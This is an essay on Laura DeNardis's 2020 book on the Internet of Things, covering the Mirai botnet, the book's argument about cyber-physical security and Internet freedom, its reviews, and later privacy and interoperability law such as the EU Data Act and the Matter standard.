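# Laura DeNardis's "The Internet in Everything" (2020): its argument, proposals and reception

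## Connected devices and DeNardis's work before the book, 2009 to 2019

Yale University Press published Laura DeNardis's *The Internet in Everything: Freedom and Security in a World with No Off Switch* in January 2020. DeNardis, an American scholar of Internet governance, writes about the spread of Internet connections from computers and phones into cars, heart monitors, household appliances and industrial machinery, and what this means for security, privacy and other rights. The book grew out of a decade of her work on the political choices involved in Internet engineering.

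### Connected objects

The book's subject is usually called the Internet of Things (IoT), meaning physical objects, from thermostats to pacemakers, that send and receive data over a network. The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, defines it more formally as a "global infrastructure for the information society" that interconnects physical and virtual things. DeNardis prefers a wider term, cyber-physical system, for any system in which computers and networks sense and act on the physical world. Her term includes power plants and factories as well as gadgets, and it emphasizes that these systems act on the physical world.

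A sensor is a device that turns a physical condition into data. In a gas pipeline, a pressure sensor in the pipe wall has a thin diaphragm that bends as the pressure rises. The bending alters an electrical signal, which a small circuit converts into a number. A cable or radio link carries the number to a control computer, perhaps hundreds of miles away, where software compares it with a limit that an engineer has set. If the number is too high, the software sends a command over the network to an actuator, a device that turns data into a physical action. Here it is an electric motor, which turns a stem to close a valve and stop the gas. The sensor then sends its next reading, and the process repeats without anyone having to look at a screen.

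An attacker can interfere with any link in that loop. Falsifying the sensor's reading can make the software leave a valve open when it should close. An attacker can also forge the command without touching the sensor, or flood the network with traffic to cut operators off from their equipment. DeNardis, who then taught at American University, gave the university's magazine the more everyday examples of sabotaged car brakes and a hacked device that drove the temperature in someone's home up to 100 degrees.

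### Who governed the Internet

DeNardis had spent years describing the institutions that made the rules for the older Internet. In *Five Destabilizing Trends in Internet Governance* (2015), she defines Internet governance as administering and coordinating the technologies that keep the Internet operational, and making policy around them. She divides it into six functions: managing names and numbers, setting technical standards, arranging access and interconnection, maintaining cybersecurity, setting the policies of private platforms, and using infrastructure to enforce intellectual property rights.

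Different bodies do these jobs. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a private nonprofit in California, oversees domain names and the numerical addresses behind them. When DeNardis wrote, it still did so under a contract with the US Department of Commerce. Technical experts, most of them employees of technology companies, write the standards at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the World Wide Web Consortium and dozens of similar organizations. Telecommunications companies connect their networks through private contracts. Facebook and Google set rules on speech and privacy through their terms of service. Governments pass laws on cybercrime, privacy, child protection and trade.

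No single body controls the Internet. In February 2014, DeNardis told Joanne Myers at the Carnegie Council in New York that people often asked her whether Google, the US government or the United Nations should control it. She said the question "makes no sense on its face" because there are so many layers. Her list did not include the agencies that approve pacemakers, inspect pipelines or recall cars.

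### Technical design as politics

DeNardis trained as an engineer at Dartmouth and Cornell and worked as a networking consultant. Her doctorate, from Virginia Tech, is in science and technology studies, which examines how societies and technologies shape each other. She told the Carnegie Council audience that her interest in cybersecurity went back to 1988, when the Morris worm, an early self-spreading program, took down roughly 10 percent of the Internet. She was then a graduate student at Cornell, in the same building as the worm's author, who was also a graduate student there.

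*Protocol Politics* (2009) was DeNardis's first full argument for her recurring claim that technical design decisions are also political. The book follows Internet Protocol version 6 (IPv6), one of the protocols, or sets of rules, by which computers exchange data. Every device on the Internet needs an address, and by 1990 engineers could see that the existing version would run out of them. In the following years they chose a replacement with room for 340 undecillion addresses (340 followed by 36 zeros). They rejected a rival family of protocols that came from another standards organization and had the support of most Western European governments. The Internet Governance Lab's *Celebrating 10 years of Protocol Politics* (2019) summarizes the book's thesis as the claim that protocols are "political as well as technical artifacts." DeNardis argues that the choice of IPv6 also kept control of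 the Internet's architecture with the engineers who already had it.

The consultant Tom Vest, reviewing the book for Cisco's *Internet Protocol Journal*, called it important and its framing legitimate, but thought the framing led DeNardis to overreach. He noted that Europe was not united behind the rival protocols, since European network operators had begun organizing around the Internet's own in 1989, before her story starts. Vest also complained that DeNardis treats technical expertise only as a source of institutional authority and says little about its content, when "not every wish is translatable into running code." This seems right, but it narrows her claim without refuting it, because engineers may still face a political choice among the designs that work, even if they have no say over which ones do.

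*The Global War for Internet Governance* (2014) extended the claim from one protocol to Internet governance as a whole. "Arrangements of technical architecture are also arrangements of power in modern society," DeNardis told the Carnegie Council audience. One of her examples was the web suffix .amazon. The retailer applied to run it, the countries that contain the Amazon rainforest objected, and the dispute went to ICANN, a private nonprofit. Another was Egypt, whose government had cut off all Internet access. She argued that governments and media companies that lose control of content turn to the infrastructure underneath it.

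The 2015 essay applies this way of thinking to five threats to the Internet's stability:

- a loss of trust after large data breaches and the disclosures of US surveillance by Edward Snowden;
- the use of the domain name system for censorship, surveillance and copyright enforcement;
- uncertainty over the planned end of US oversight of names and numbers;
- attempts to lay national borders over the network, for instance by requiring companies to store data locally;
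- a return to closed, proprietary services.

Nearly all the evidence in the 2015 essay concerns information about people. Its examples include hackers taking the card details of 40 million customers from the retailer Target, and the personal records of an estimated 22 million current and former federal employees from the US government. Connected objects get a passing mention early on and one paragraph near the end, where DeNardis writes that the Internet is "no longer a communication network, but a control network." The book's central idea was therefore already in print in 2015, but only as a closing remark. The essay also uses the book's method. DeNardis insists that the stable running of the infrastructure and the protection of human rights belong in the same discussion, and she offers encryption by default as a measure that serves both.

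### The Mirai attack

A year later, connected objects were front-page news. In the summer of 2016, three young Americans, Paras Jha, Josiah White and Dalton Norman, built a botnet out of household and office equipment. A botnet is a large number of hijacked devices that one attacker directs. Their software was called Mirai, Japanese for "the future."

*Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (2017), a measurement study by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, is the best account of Mirai. An infected device sent probes to roughly random Internet addresses to find machines that accepted remote logins through Telnet, an old and insecure protocol. When one answered, Mirai tried ten username and password pairs from a built-in list of 62. These were factory settings that owners had never changed, including "admin," "password" and "123456." If a pair worked, the device sent the victim's address and login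 to a server, and a separate program logged in and installed the malware. Mirai then deleted its own file, shut out rival malware, and scanned for more victims while it waited for commands. Restarting the device removed the infection, but it could be infected again.

Most of the infected devices the researchers could identify were security cameras, digital video recorders and home routers. The botnet appeared on August 1, 2016. Within a minute, 834 devices were scanning. The botnet had infected 11,000 devices within ten minutes and about 64,500 within 20 hours, and through September it held between 200,000 and 300,000. On September 21 it hit the blog of the security journalist Brian Krebs with 623 gigabits of traffic per second, 35 times the average of the site's earlier attacks. Jha then posted the source code on a criminal forum, according to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department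 Announces Charges and Guilty Pleas in Three Computer Crime Cases* (2017), and other people began running their own versions.

One of those versions caused the outage that made Mirai famous. On October 21, 2016, it flooded Dyn, a New Hampshire company that ran part of the domain name system, the directory that translates a name such as cnn.com into a numerical address. The websites' servers were working, but browsers couldn't look up their addresses. MIT Technology Review reported in *Massive Internet Outage Could Be a Sign of Things to Come* (2016) that the trouble began at about 7:10 a.m. Eastern time and that a second wave followed at 11:52. The outage affected the magazine's own site, along with Reddit, Spotify and *The New York Times*. Court documents also list Twitter, Amazon, PayPal, Tumblr and Netflix, which people could reach only intermittently or not at all for several hours that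 day.

The attackers were probably trying to take down Sony's PlayStation Network, and the rest of the Dyn outage was collateral damage. Antonakakis and colleagues noticed that the addresses under attack at Dyn all belonged to name servers for PlayStation, and that the same botnet attacked other gaming services between its attacks on Dyn. A later prosecution supported this interpretation. According to the US Department of Justice's *Individual Pleads Guilty to Participating in Internet-of-Things Cyberattack in 2016* (2020), the defendant, a minor at the time of the attack, admitted to taking part in it, and the court documents describe an effort to knock the PlayStation Network offline. Sony estimated its losses at about $2.7 million in net revenue.

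Measurements of the Dyn attack do not support the figure in American University's magazine, which wrote of vulnerabilities in "millions" of devices in its article on DeNardis's forthcoming book. Antonakakis and colleagues put Mirai's peak at 600,000 infections, at the end of November, five weeks after the attack. A sample that Dyn supplied from the day of the attack held about 107,000 attacking addresses, of which 71 percent matched machines that the researchers had seen scanning for Mirai; other hosts may have joined in. Dyn's own estimate was similar, possibly 100,000 devices, according to the AFP report *Maybe 100,000 hijacked devices used in cyber attack* (2016).

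The larger number probably comes from counting addresses. In its first statement, Dyn cited tens of millions of them, as Channel Futures reported in *Dyn* (2016). But ordinary computers retry failed lookups, and Dyn later explained that these retries had increased the traffic and were hard to distinguish from the attack. Network providers also keep reassigning addresses, so one camera can appear under many. Over seven months, the researchers counted Mirai probes from 55.4 million addresses, and they warn against treating such totals as the size of the botnet.

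The smaller figure makes the episode more worrying, if anything, because about a hundred thousand cheap devices with factory passwords were enough to make some of the largest sites in the world unreachable. The people who suffered were mostly not the people who owned the devices. Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam had about 41 percent of the infections in September, while half the targets were in the United States. Mirai is limited evidence for a book about cyber-physical systems, however, because it used physical objects to attack a communication network. It did not make brakes fail or valves close, so DeNardis needed other cases to show how attacks through a network could harm physical systems.

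### From the 2017 article to the book

By then she was already working on the book, which took her about four years. Her publications in this period covered both Internet governance and connected devices. In November 2016, a month after the Dyn outage, *The Rising Geopolitics of Internet Governance* (DeNardis, Goldstein and Gross, 2016) described two incompatible visions of the global Internet, a universal network under distributed governance and a network under state sovereignty. A year later, DeNardis and Mark Raymond of the University of Oklahoma published *The Internet of Things as a Global Policy Frontier* (2017) in the *UC Davis Law Review*. They also wrote a paper on fitting cyber-physical systems into the "global cyber regime complex," the overlapping institutions and rules that deal with cyberspace, which appears in a collection from Columbia SIPA (2022).

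DeNardis tried out the book's themes in talks before it was published. At a symposium in March 2018 she called cybersecurity "the human rights issue of our time," as quoted in the Internet Governance Lab's *Recap* (2018). That November she gave a keynote in The Hague under the same title as her law review article and discussed the forthcoming book, according to the lab's *Dr. Laura DeNardis Offers Keynote at The Hague Program for Cyber Norms* (2018). At Columbia University in 2019, she asked what Russian interference in elections would have looked like if it had gone through connected devices instead of social media, according to the lab's *Laura DeNardis Speaks on Global Governance and Cyber Conflict at Columbia SIPA* (2019).

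The hardcover of DeNardis's *The Internet in Everything* (2020) came out on January 7, 2020, according to Harvard Book Store, and has 286 pages, according to *Laura DeNardis, The Internet in Everything* (Falencik, 2021). The book's table of contents lists eight chapters in three parts. Part one, "From Communication to Control," contains "After the Internet" and "The Cyber-Physical Disruption." Part two, "The Global Politics of Cyber-Physical Systems," has one chapter each on privacy, security and interoperability. Part three, "Rethinking Internet Freedom and Governance," contains "The Internet Freedom Oxymoron," a chapter on the disruption of existing governance institutions, and "The Cyber-Physical Policy Moment."

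DeNardis opened *The Global War for Internet Governance* with a chapter called "The Internet Governance Oxymoron," about how companies and engineers, rather than governments, do much of the governing. In *The Internet in Everything*, the sixth chapter's title adapts this one, applying "oxymoron" to Internet freedom.

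## The book's argument and its reviews, 2020 to 2021

DeNardis develops a single argument across the book's three parts. It has four steps:

1. The Internet once carried messages between people. It now also operates physical things, including vehicles, medical equipment and home appliances.
2. An outage or an attack can therefore injure or kill people, when it used to cost them only their access to information.
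3. A government that can reach these systems over the network can disrupt life in another country, so control of the infrastructure is a source of political power.
4. Policymakers should therefore give infrastructure the attention they now give to content, meaning what people post, share and read online.

DeNardis takes the first step in the book's opening pages, where she writes that the Internet is "no longer merely a communications system" but a control system. She suggests in the same passage that this change may matter more than the move from an industrial society to an information society. Richard Hill, a former senior official at the ITU, quotes the passage in full in his long review, *In Everything, Freedom for Whom?* The publisher's summary goes further, claiming that there is "no longer a meaningful distinction between physical and virtual worlds." The argument does not depend on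 a claim that strong. A gas valve and the software that controls it are still different things, and either can fail without the other, but the argument requires only that someone who interferes with the software can move the valve.

DeNardis uses "infrastructure" to mean more than cables. In her December 2020 essay *Disinformation gets physical*, she lists cloud providers, domain name registries, payment firms, network operators, hosting companies and the operators of connected devices. Users rarely notice these companies, yet she calls them "the internet's most powerful control points." One of her examples is the web host Squarespace, which took down the site of America's Frontline Doctors for spurious claims about COVID-19, including that people did not need masks.

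Reviewers understood the fourth step differently. Falencik thinks DeNardis wants attention to shift from content to infrastructure, while Musiani (2021), in *L’Internet “delle cose” darà ancora spazio all’umano?*, thinks she wants infrastructure to get as much attention as content. The Squarespace example fits Musiani's reading better, because a hosting company settled a dispute about content.

### "No off switch"

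The book's subtitle describes a world with "No Off Switch." People can turn off their phones, but as hospital patients they still depend on networks outside their control. DeNardis writes in the December essay that she can "live abundantly" without ever having been on Facebook or Instagram, but that she cannot live, work or socialize without the underlying systems. People who own no connected devices are almost as dependent on these systems.

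On July 19, 2024, a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. In Georgetown University's *Is Global Tech Infrastructure Too Vulnerable?* (2024), DeNardis cites Microsoft's estimate that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 percent of all Windows devices. The damage was much larger than that share suggests because customers for such security services include airlines, banks and hospitals. Airlines canceled flights, hospitals postponed procedures, and families slept on airport floors. DeNardis concluded that an outage can seriously affect even people who have never been online. The episode supports her claim that everyone depends on networks, but it is weaker evidence about connected objects because the machines that crashed were ordinary computers.

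Falencik reads DeNardis as saying that the Internet of Things will intrude on people's lives whether they want it or not. She finds this debatable because many devices are optional and so trivial that consumers may reject them. Her main example is connected toys, and she is right about them, since a parent who worries about strangers reaching a child through a talking doll can buy an ordinary doll.

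Falencik's objection works for gadgets that people buy for themselves, but not for other people's devices or for public infrastructure. DeNardis told American University's magazine that someone who watches the Super Bowl at a friend's home may not know that the friend's devices are picking them up. The guest did not choose the devices and never saw any terms and conditions. This is a minor case, since it lasts one evening and friends can ask each other to unplug things. Falencik mentions a better counterexample herself when she lists license-plate readers, which help the police find stolen cars and wanted people, among the benefits of connected systems. The readers have to scan everyone else's cars too, and a driver can refuse only by not driving. Similarly, refusing to own a security camera did not help people reach Twitter during the Mirai attack.

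### Security as a human rights issue

In the December 2020 essay, DeNardis calls cybersecurity "a great human rights issue of our time." In a 2018 talk, she had called it "the" human rights issue. The later wording is more cautious because it doesn't rank cybersecurity above problems such as war or hunger. She argues that rights people already have now depend on computer security.

The most direct case is bodily safety. Courteney O'Connor, who reviewed the book for the *LSE Review of Books* in November 2020, points out that anyone with a modern implanted heart device is part of the Internet of Things. DeNardis worries about false data in medical devices. An insulin pump that acts on a false glucose reading, for example, delivers the wrong dose. In her examples from 2024, ransomware attacks (in which criminals lock up a computer system and demand payment) had already forced ambulances to divert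 from emergency rooms and kept patients from getting care.

Privacy is another of these rights. DeNardis argues that connected objects collect data in intimate parts of life, well beyond what Facebook and Google already gather. In a passage that Falencik quotes, she complains that policymakers treat the advantages of mass data collection as a public good and the harms as "an individual problem." She thinks privacy also serves public purposes, just as freedom of expression protects democratic stability as well as individual speakers.

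The human rights framing is limited because human rights law mainly binds governments, while private companies make and run most of these devices. A government that leaves its citizens' pacemakers open to attack may be failing them, but the framing alone does not establish what the manufacturer owes them.

### How connected objects could disrupt an election

DeNardis explained the threat to democracy in an essay for The Conversation in March 2020, during the US presidential primaries. She argued that a foreign attacker would not need to hack voting machines, because connected objects offered three other means of attack.

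| Route | What had already happened | What DeNardis thought possible |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking information | Mirai cut off access to Reddit and Twitter in 2016. The FBI arrested a hacker for allegedly flooding a California congressional candidate's website with false requests. | Hijacked devices could block campaign sites, official pages on how and where to vote, and news reports of the results. |
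| Keeping voters away | Over several years, attackers with suspected links to Russia disrupted Ukraine's power systems. | An attacker could cut the power, fake weather or traffic reports, or hack home alarms and water systems in chosen districts. |
| More convincing phishing | Deceptive messages gave hackers access to Democratic National Committee emails in 2016. | Messages could mention personal facts recorded by a car, a sink or a coffee machine. |

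All the events in the middle column were real, but none was the kind of attack DeNardis feared. Mirai used connected objects, but probably to attack a gaming service. The attack on the California candidate was aimed at a campaign, but she does not say that it used connected objects. She does not link the Ukrainian disruptions to a vote, and the hackers who got into the Democratic emails did not need data from connected objects.

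Her three routes are not equally plausible. Blocking a website takes only a botnet, and Mirai's code was already public. Keeping voters away is much harder. The attacker has to find a district where the result will be close and cause enough trouble to keep people at home, while hoping it hurts one side more than the other. People who have already voted early or by mail would not be affected. DeNardis thought local disruption in swing districts would be more likely to escape scrutiny than a hack of the voting machines. She may be right, but a disruption that escapes notice may also be too small to change the result.

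After the election, in the December essay, DeNardis called this kind of disruption feasible "and even easy." As evidence, she cited an artist in Berlin who had rolled a wagon full of cell phones down a street. Google Maps registered the phones as slow traffic and turned the street red. This shows that faking a traffic jam is easy, but not that a fake jam would keep anyone from voting. She dismissed the accusations of fraud and corrupt voting machines in 2020 as unsupported and did not claim that anyone had used connected objects to interfere.

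The Berlin stunt leads to the essay's most original idea, the "transductive" attack, which DeNardis names after the engineering term for what a sensor does. An attacker who warms the air around a thermometer does not need to touch the software, because the system will authenticate the false reading, perhaps encrypt it, and pass it on as reliable data. DeNardis compares this to a deepfake.

She then writes that stronger security for connected objects could thwart every kind of disinformation in the essay, but this does not fit well with her own example of the wagon. Better passwords and encryption would not have helped there, because the phones were genuine and reported their positions correctly. Her claim holds only if security includes checks on the physical world, such as comparing one sensor with others nearby. DeNardis seems to accept this, since she says the work now involves mechanical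 engineering as much as information engineering.

### Why she calls Internet freedom an oxymoron

The book has a chapter on Internet freedom, a political ideal that dominated earlier debates about the Internet. DeNardis writes that Internet freedom usually means freedom for content, especially freedom of expression and freedom from government regulation, and has "rarely" involved the technical architecture. A column in the Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay quotes this passage and another, in which she explains that governments can seldom censor or monitor communication on their own, so they do it through the private companies that own the networks and platforms.

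DeNardis sees a contradiction in how the free flow of content is funded. Companies give away their services and earn money from targeted advertising, which requires them to collect data about users constantly. Governments can then obtain the data from the companies. People may therefore be free to say what they like on a system that constantly monitors them. Hill disputes her claim that government surveillance works mainly through requests to companies. He understands the Snowden disclosures to show that the US government also collects a great deal of data itself. If he is right, changing the advertising business would limit state surveillance less than her account implies.

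Connected machines make the older idea of freedom harder to apply. In the chapter, DeNardis asks whether a 3D-printed gun is protected as speech. The design file is information that people can publish and share, but a printer can turn it into a weapon. A rule that protects the file as speech therefore also affects who can make a gun.

DeNardis is skeptical of the motives behind the ideal of Internet freedom. She argues that the US government's version matched the country's free speech tradition but also helped American technology companies stay dominant and supported foreign policy aims. In an interview with John Sakellariadis for the New Books Network, she called Internet freedom a "somewhat fetishized ideal."

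She therefore rejects the goal of restoring or preserving a "free and open" Internet, which she considers a "backward-looking idealization," and proposes "progressively moving closer to freedom" instead. One advantage of her goal is that nobody has to agree on when the Internet was free. But it is difficult to judge a policy by it, because DeNardis also argues that the free flow of content can come at the expense of privacy. A law that improves one and harms the other might count as a move toward freedom or away from it.

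Hill agrees with the forward-looking aim but thinks DeNardis is too gentle about the past. She writes that many chapters of Internet innovation "have proceeded well without heavy regulatory constraints." Hill replies that this is true only if "well" means fast rather than safely and deliberately. He has a point, since much of her book is about insecure devices.

### What the reviewers thought

The reviews were favorable. O'Connor called the book one of the "starkest and clearest statements" available to people who work on security, and found it easy to read despite some dense technical sections. Falencik judged it "a thorough, accessible read," although she thought DeNardis built up a "novel-like fear" by listing one threatened system after another. Hill highly recommended it, particularly to policymakers. John Thornhill of the *Financial Times* named it one of the best technology books of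 2020 and called it "sobering and important," according to the publisher's blurb.

Some of the praise came from people close to DeNardis's field or work. In July 2020, a commentator on CircleID, a website about Internet infrastructure, called the book a must-read. The commentator was promoting a conference where DeNardis was to speak that week. Musiani, who had worked with DeNardis on an earlier book, praised the way this one combines scholarship with writing for a wider public.

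Hill's recommendation is more persuasive because he often disagrees with DeNardis. He doubts her statement that blockchain already underlies mainstream financial services, for which he found no reference, and he thinks she exaggerates how radical the Internet's original design was. He also believes that the most important emerging question is who gets the economic value of data, which she largely leaves aside. Yet he accepts her main argument and thinks the book confirms what part of civil society had been saying for some time. The reviewers mostly valued the book for stating the problem clearly and bringing its parts together, and none denied that the Internet had become a control system.

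Hill's most serious complaint is that the book is "US-centric, to the point of sometimes appearing biased." DeNardis acknowledges that most Internet users live outside the West, but Hill thinks her examples and wording show an American point of view. By his account, she never writes "alleged" before Russian election interference or espionage, but uses it for certain American actions. She warns that Russia should not have easy access to sensors in the US energy grid and does not mention the reverse. She also says that privacy advocates have historically treated privacy as an individual problem, but Hill says advocates outside the United States have consistently taken a global view.

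These are fair criticisms, and they also apply to the March 2020 essay, in which the attackers are foreign and the voters are American. But Hill's claim that the book mentions no American cyber activities except those Snowden revealed is too broad, since elsewhere in the review he credits DeNardis with describing attacks that used malware leaked from a US government stockpile. Her skepticism about the American Internet freedom agenda is also evidence against a simple pro-American bias. Still, a more even-handed treatment would have strengthened her argument that countries can disrupt physical systems across borders, because American operations abroad support it as much as Russian ones do.

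### DeNardis's later statements

DeNardis repeated the argument after the CrowdStrike outage in 2024, including the line about human rights, but she was more measured about the scale of the danger. The abstract of the book's security chapter, *Cyber-Physical Security* (2020), calls cybersecurity governance "an existential concern in society." Four years later, she acknowledged that people had been predicting a "digital Pearl Harbor" for decades and that the attacks so far had been "highly problematic but not globally catastrophic." She thought the worst attacks would be on the energy grid or satellites. "Existential" therefore seems to overstate what had happened by then, though her basic claim that outages can hurt people does not depend on a global catastrophe.

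By then much of her public work was about artificial intelligence. Georgetown University appointed her the first director of its Center for Digital Ethics in October 2023. The center's *All News and Announcements* lists talks in 2024 on AI and cybersecurity, military AI, and AI and democracy. In November 2025, she spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations about the implications of recent government-linked, AI-enabled hacking for cybersecurity and governance, according to the center's *CDE Director Laura DeNardis featured on AI governance panel* (2025).

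## Proposals on privacy, interoperability and who makes the rules, and what followed

### Privacy without a screen

The usual approach to online privacy is notice and choice, in which a company tells people what data it collects and they accept or refuse. Websites do this with a privacy policy and a button. In a passage that Hill quotes, DeNardis writes that notice and choice are "already problematic concepts" and "often do not apply at all" to connected objects.

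A light bulb has no screen to show a privacy notice. Its maker can put the notice in a phone app, where the person who sets up the bulb will see it but a visitor, like DeNardis's Super Bowl guest, will not. In their paper in Columbia SIPA's *Tech & Policy Initiative, Working Paper Series 2*, DeNardis and Mark Raymond expect opting out to become "effectively impossible" if cameras, microphones and location sensors keep spreading. One device may also send data through several countries with different privacy laws, and few people could understand all of those laws, let alone agree in advance to what each allows.

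Even an owner who reads every notice may have no real choice about data collection. DeNardis writes that constant collection is "part of the service itself." A thermostat, for example, cannot control the heating without measuring the temperature.

As a low minimum, DeNardis says companies should be open about what they gather and share, though she thinks even this is hard to achieve. They should also practice data minimization, collecting only the data needed for a stated purpose. Her version lets companies collect what is "necessary for innovation and operational efficiency." Minimization helps guests and passers-by more than consent does, because it limits the company whether or not anyone has agreed to anything. But "innovation" is a loose test, since a doorbell company could keep years of video on the grounds that the recordings might help it develop a new product.

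DeNardis's view of privacy as a public good is another reason not to rely on consent. A doorbell camera films neighbors and delivery workers as well as the homeowner who accepted its terms, so the homeowner's consent can't settle whether the filming is acceptable.

Hill is less willing to give up on consent. He argues that the law should apply online as it does offline, and calls for "new methods to allow users to control their data meaningfully," but doesn't describe them. Such methods might work for owners, who could change a setting or cancel a service, but it is hard to see how they would help a delivery worker.

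Hill's other reply is stronger. DeNardis writes that policymakers have to recognize the "social and economic good" of constant data collection, and Hill answers that her examples do not need today's trade in data. According to Falencik, the benefits in the book include help for disabled and elderly people, farms that use less water and pesticide, and sensors that detect leaks. A soil sensor saves the same amount of water whether or not its maker sells the readings, so Hill is right to separate collecting data from trading it. He also acknowledges that DeNardis's support for data minimization brings her close to his position.

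### The EU Data Act and US privacy law

The most relevant later law is the European Union's Data Act, *Regulation (EU) 2023/2854* (2023), which has applied since September 12, 2025. It covers connected products such as cars and medical devices. Ireland's consumer regulator, the CCPC, lists app-controlled lighting, heating and alarms among its examples.

The Act still relies on notice, but requires it before people buy or rent a product. The seller must tell them what type of data the product can generate and roughly how much, whether it can do so continuously, where it can store the data, and how they can retrieve or erase it. A web link or QR code is enough, so the product doesn't need a screen to show the notice, but customers must follow the link to read it.

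The Act does much less for everyone else, because it gives its rights to "users," meaning people who own or rent a product or receive a service connected with it. If the owner of a doorbell camera asks the maker for data about a visitor, the maker needs a valid legal basis under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, before handing them over. The maker can also anonymize the data or send only the owner's. This gives the visitor some protection against the owner, but the Act gives the visitor no new say over whether the camera records. For that, the visitor still depends on the GDPR, whose rules include data minimization.

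The Act also restricts the trade that Hill complains about. A maker may use non-personal data from a product only under a contract with the user, and may pass the data to other companies only to fulfill that contract. But the contract can allow the maker to combine many users' data and supply the results to others, as long as nobody can trace them back to a particular product. Many buyers will presumably accept such a contract without reading it, as they already do under notice and choice.

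In the United States, Congress considered comprehensive privacy bills in 2022 and 2024 but passed neither, leaving much of privacy lawmaking to the states. California's Consumer Privacy Act took effect in January 2020, the month the book came out. It lets residents find out what data a business has collected about them, ask the business to delete it and stop its sale, but they have to know which businesses to ask. Maryland's law, in effect since October 2025, is closer to DeNardis's second proposal. It limits data collection to what a business reasonably needs to provide the product or service a customer has requested. The law is stricter than her wording because it makes no general allowance for innovation.

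### Lock-in and the smart home

Interoperability is the ability of devices and systems from different makers to work together. Berg's *Interoperability* (2024) distinguishes three layers, which a smart home can illustrate. Suppose a family has lights and a front-door lock from one company and wants to add a rival's smoke alarm. When the alarm detects smoke, it should turn on the lights and unlock the door.

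The alarm first needs a way to send a message to the other devices, such as a shared radio system. Berg calls this technical interoperability. At the syntactic and semantic layer, the lock must interpret the message correctly, as a smoke warning rather than a low battery, for example. Finally, the two companies have to cooperate, for example by letting their products exchange commands and keeping the connection working after software updates. If any layer is missing, the family must buy the first company's alarm or replace the lights and the lock. Each further purchase from the same company makes leaving more expensive, which critics call lock-in.

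DeNardis writes that companies sometimes choose proprietary specifications to weaken competition and "lock in customer bases." O'Reilly's *Chapter 10. Interoperability*, part of a design handbook, attributes many closed systems to convenience, because a single company's devices are often the easiest to get working together. A company may build a closed system for convenience and later find that lock-in is profitable.

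The family owns the lock, but the maker usually keeps the rights to the software inside it. DeNardis argues that such intellectual property rights let manufacturers control the flow of data and restrict what people can do with objects they own. EU lawmakers gave more weight to design, observing in the preamble to the Data Act that manufacturers often decide which data a product generates and who can access them "despite having no legal right to those data." If so, weakening patents or copyright would not be enough to give owners control.

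Open standards, published specifications that any maker may build to, are the obvious remedy for lock-in, but DeNardis does not regard the bodies that write them as neutral. Most participants work for companies with a stake in the result, and although anyone may take part, doing so requires expertise and often money. She also thinks many standards exist to earn royalties from the patents behind them. Hill objects that the main international bodies require reasonable and non-discriminatory licensing. Reasonable terms can still include a royalty, so his point limits her claim more than it refutes it.

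### When incompatibility is useful

According to Falencik, DeNardis also argues that fragmentation among connected objects can act as a check on weak spots in global networks. This argument is in tension with her criticism of lock-in and with a common view among engineers. *Is Fragmentation a Threat to the Success of the Internet of Things?* (2018), for example, describes incompatible technologies as an obstacle to devices working together and to new services that reuse their data.

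Smart homes illustrate why DeNardis's argument is reasonable. If the smoke alarm can unlock the front door, a burglar who takes over the alarm can unlock the door too. If the two products were incompatible, the burglar would have to break into the lock's own system.

But incompatibility is not very reliable protection. The alarm and the lock may both use the family's Wi-Fi even if they can't exchange commands. Raymond and DeNardis give the example of an attacker who gets into a factory's heating and ventilation system and from there reaches customer data on the same network. Mirai spread through factory-set passwords, without a shared smart-home standard. If a home has only one brand of device, a flaw in that company's software could expose every device in the house, and those in other customers' houses.

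DeNardis's warning about Russia and US energy-grid sensors concerns access more than compatibility. Engineers can build a grid sensor to a published standard and keep it off the public Internet. A lock can accept a smoke warning from one alarm and reject every command from outside the house. Much of the tension in her position goes away if devices use common standards but only a few of them are authorized to send commands.

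Some of it remains. If every manufacturer uses the same code, they also share its mistakes, and variety would then limit the damage.

Matter, a smart-home standard that the Connectivity Standards Alliance released in October 2022, follows this approach. The alliance is an industry group whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Samsung. Matter devices communicate over IPv6, the protocol in DeNardis's first book, and can work within the home without sending each command through the manufacturer's server. A new device has to present a digital certificate when it joins, and each device keeps a list of who may control it. An owner can connect one device to several companies' apps. In the example, the family could buy the rival's alarm and use a Matter controller to link it to the lock.

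Matter reduces lock-in but does not end it. Companies can reserve extra features for their own apps, and the standard does not govern what they do with the data they receive. Many makers also start from the same open-source code, so a flaw in it could affect products from several of them. Berg's general warning also applies to Matter: a dominant firm can set the terms on which others connect, and interoperability can itself strengthen lock-in to an ecosystem or create privacy risks.

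The Data Act addresses lock-in by giving users free access to the data their products generate, in a machine-readable format and, where feasible, in real time. Users can also have the maker send the data to a company of their choice. The European Commission's *EU Data Act gives users control over data from connected devices* (2025) promotes this as a way to find cheaper repairs. The largest online platforms, which EU law calls "gatekeepers," are not allowed to receive data this way, presumably because they already hold so much.

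Since September 12, 2026, makers have also had to design products so that users can easily access the data, directly where relevant and technically feasible. The law firm Heuking (2026) notes that this duty covers only products newly placed on the market, so a thermostat already installed in someone's home does not have to be changed.

These rights cover raw data and data the maker has lightly processed, but not what its software infers from them. They also don't cover commands. The family can send its heating data to an independent engineer, but the rules do not require the lock to accept commands from a rival's alarm. The Act also lets users and makers agree to restrict sharing that would undermine a product's legal security requirements and seriously endanger people's health or safety. Lawmakers thus made openness the default but accepted part of DeNardis's case for keeping some systems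 closed.

### Who should make the rules

DeNardis argues that the poor state of privacy, security and interoperability means "private-sector-led governance" must be open to debate. In her view, market incentives often discourage companies from protecting privacy, and voluntary self-regulation is not enough. She also writes that the Internet's architectural principles "are not fixed," and should not be. If she is right, policymakers need not reject a proposed rule just because it conflicts with the Internet's original design.

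DeNardis writes that data localization requirements, which make companies keep data inside a country, "do not match the way cross-border technology works in practice." Hill thinks this contradicts her view that technology should not dictate policy, and he wants a serious discussion of the economics instead. He is right about the contradiction. DeNardis and Raymond make a better argument for her conclusion in their paper, where they warn that incompatible national rules may force companies to run a different system in each country. A government can weigh that cost against the benefits of keeping data at home.

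Hill also disputes her description of privacy as "a multistakeholder problem requiring multistakeholder solutions." Multistakeholder governance is rule-making shared by companies, governments, engineers and civil society. Hill asks why companies would help write strong privacy rules when, as DeNardis herself says, they have little incentive to protect privacy. He adds that this model never fully dealt with the priorities that a United Nations working group set in 2005, which included security, spam and the cost of connecting networks. But governments also have a mixed record, as the failed privacy bills in Congress show.

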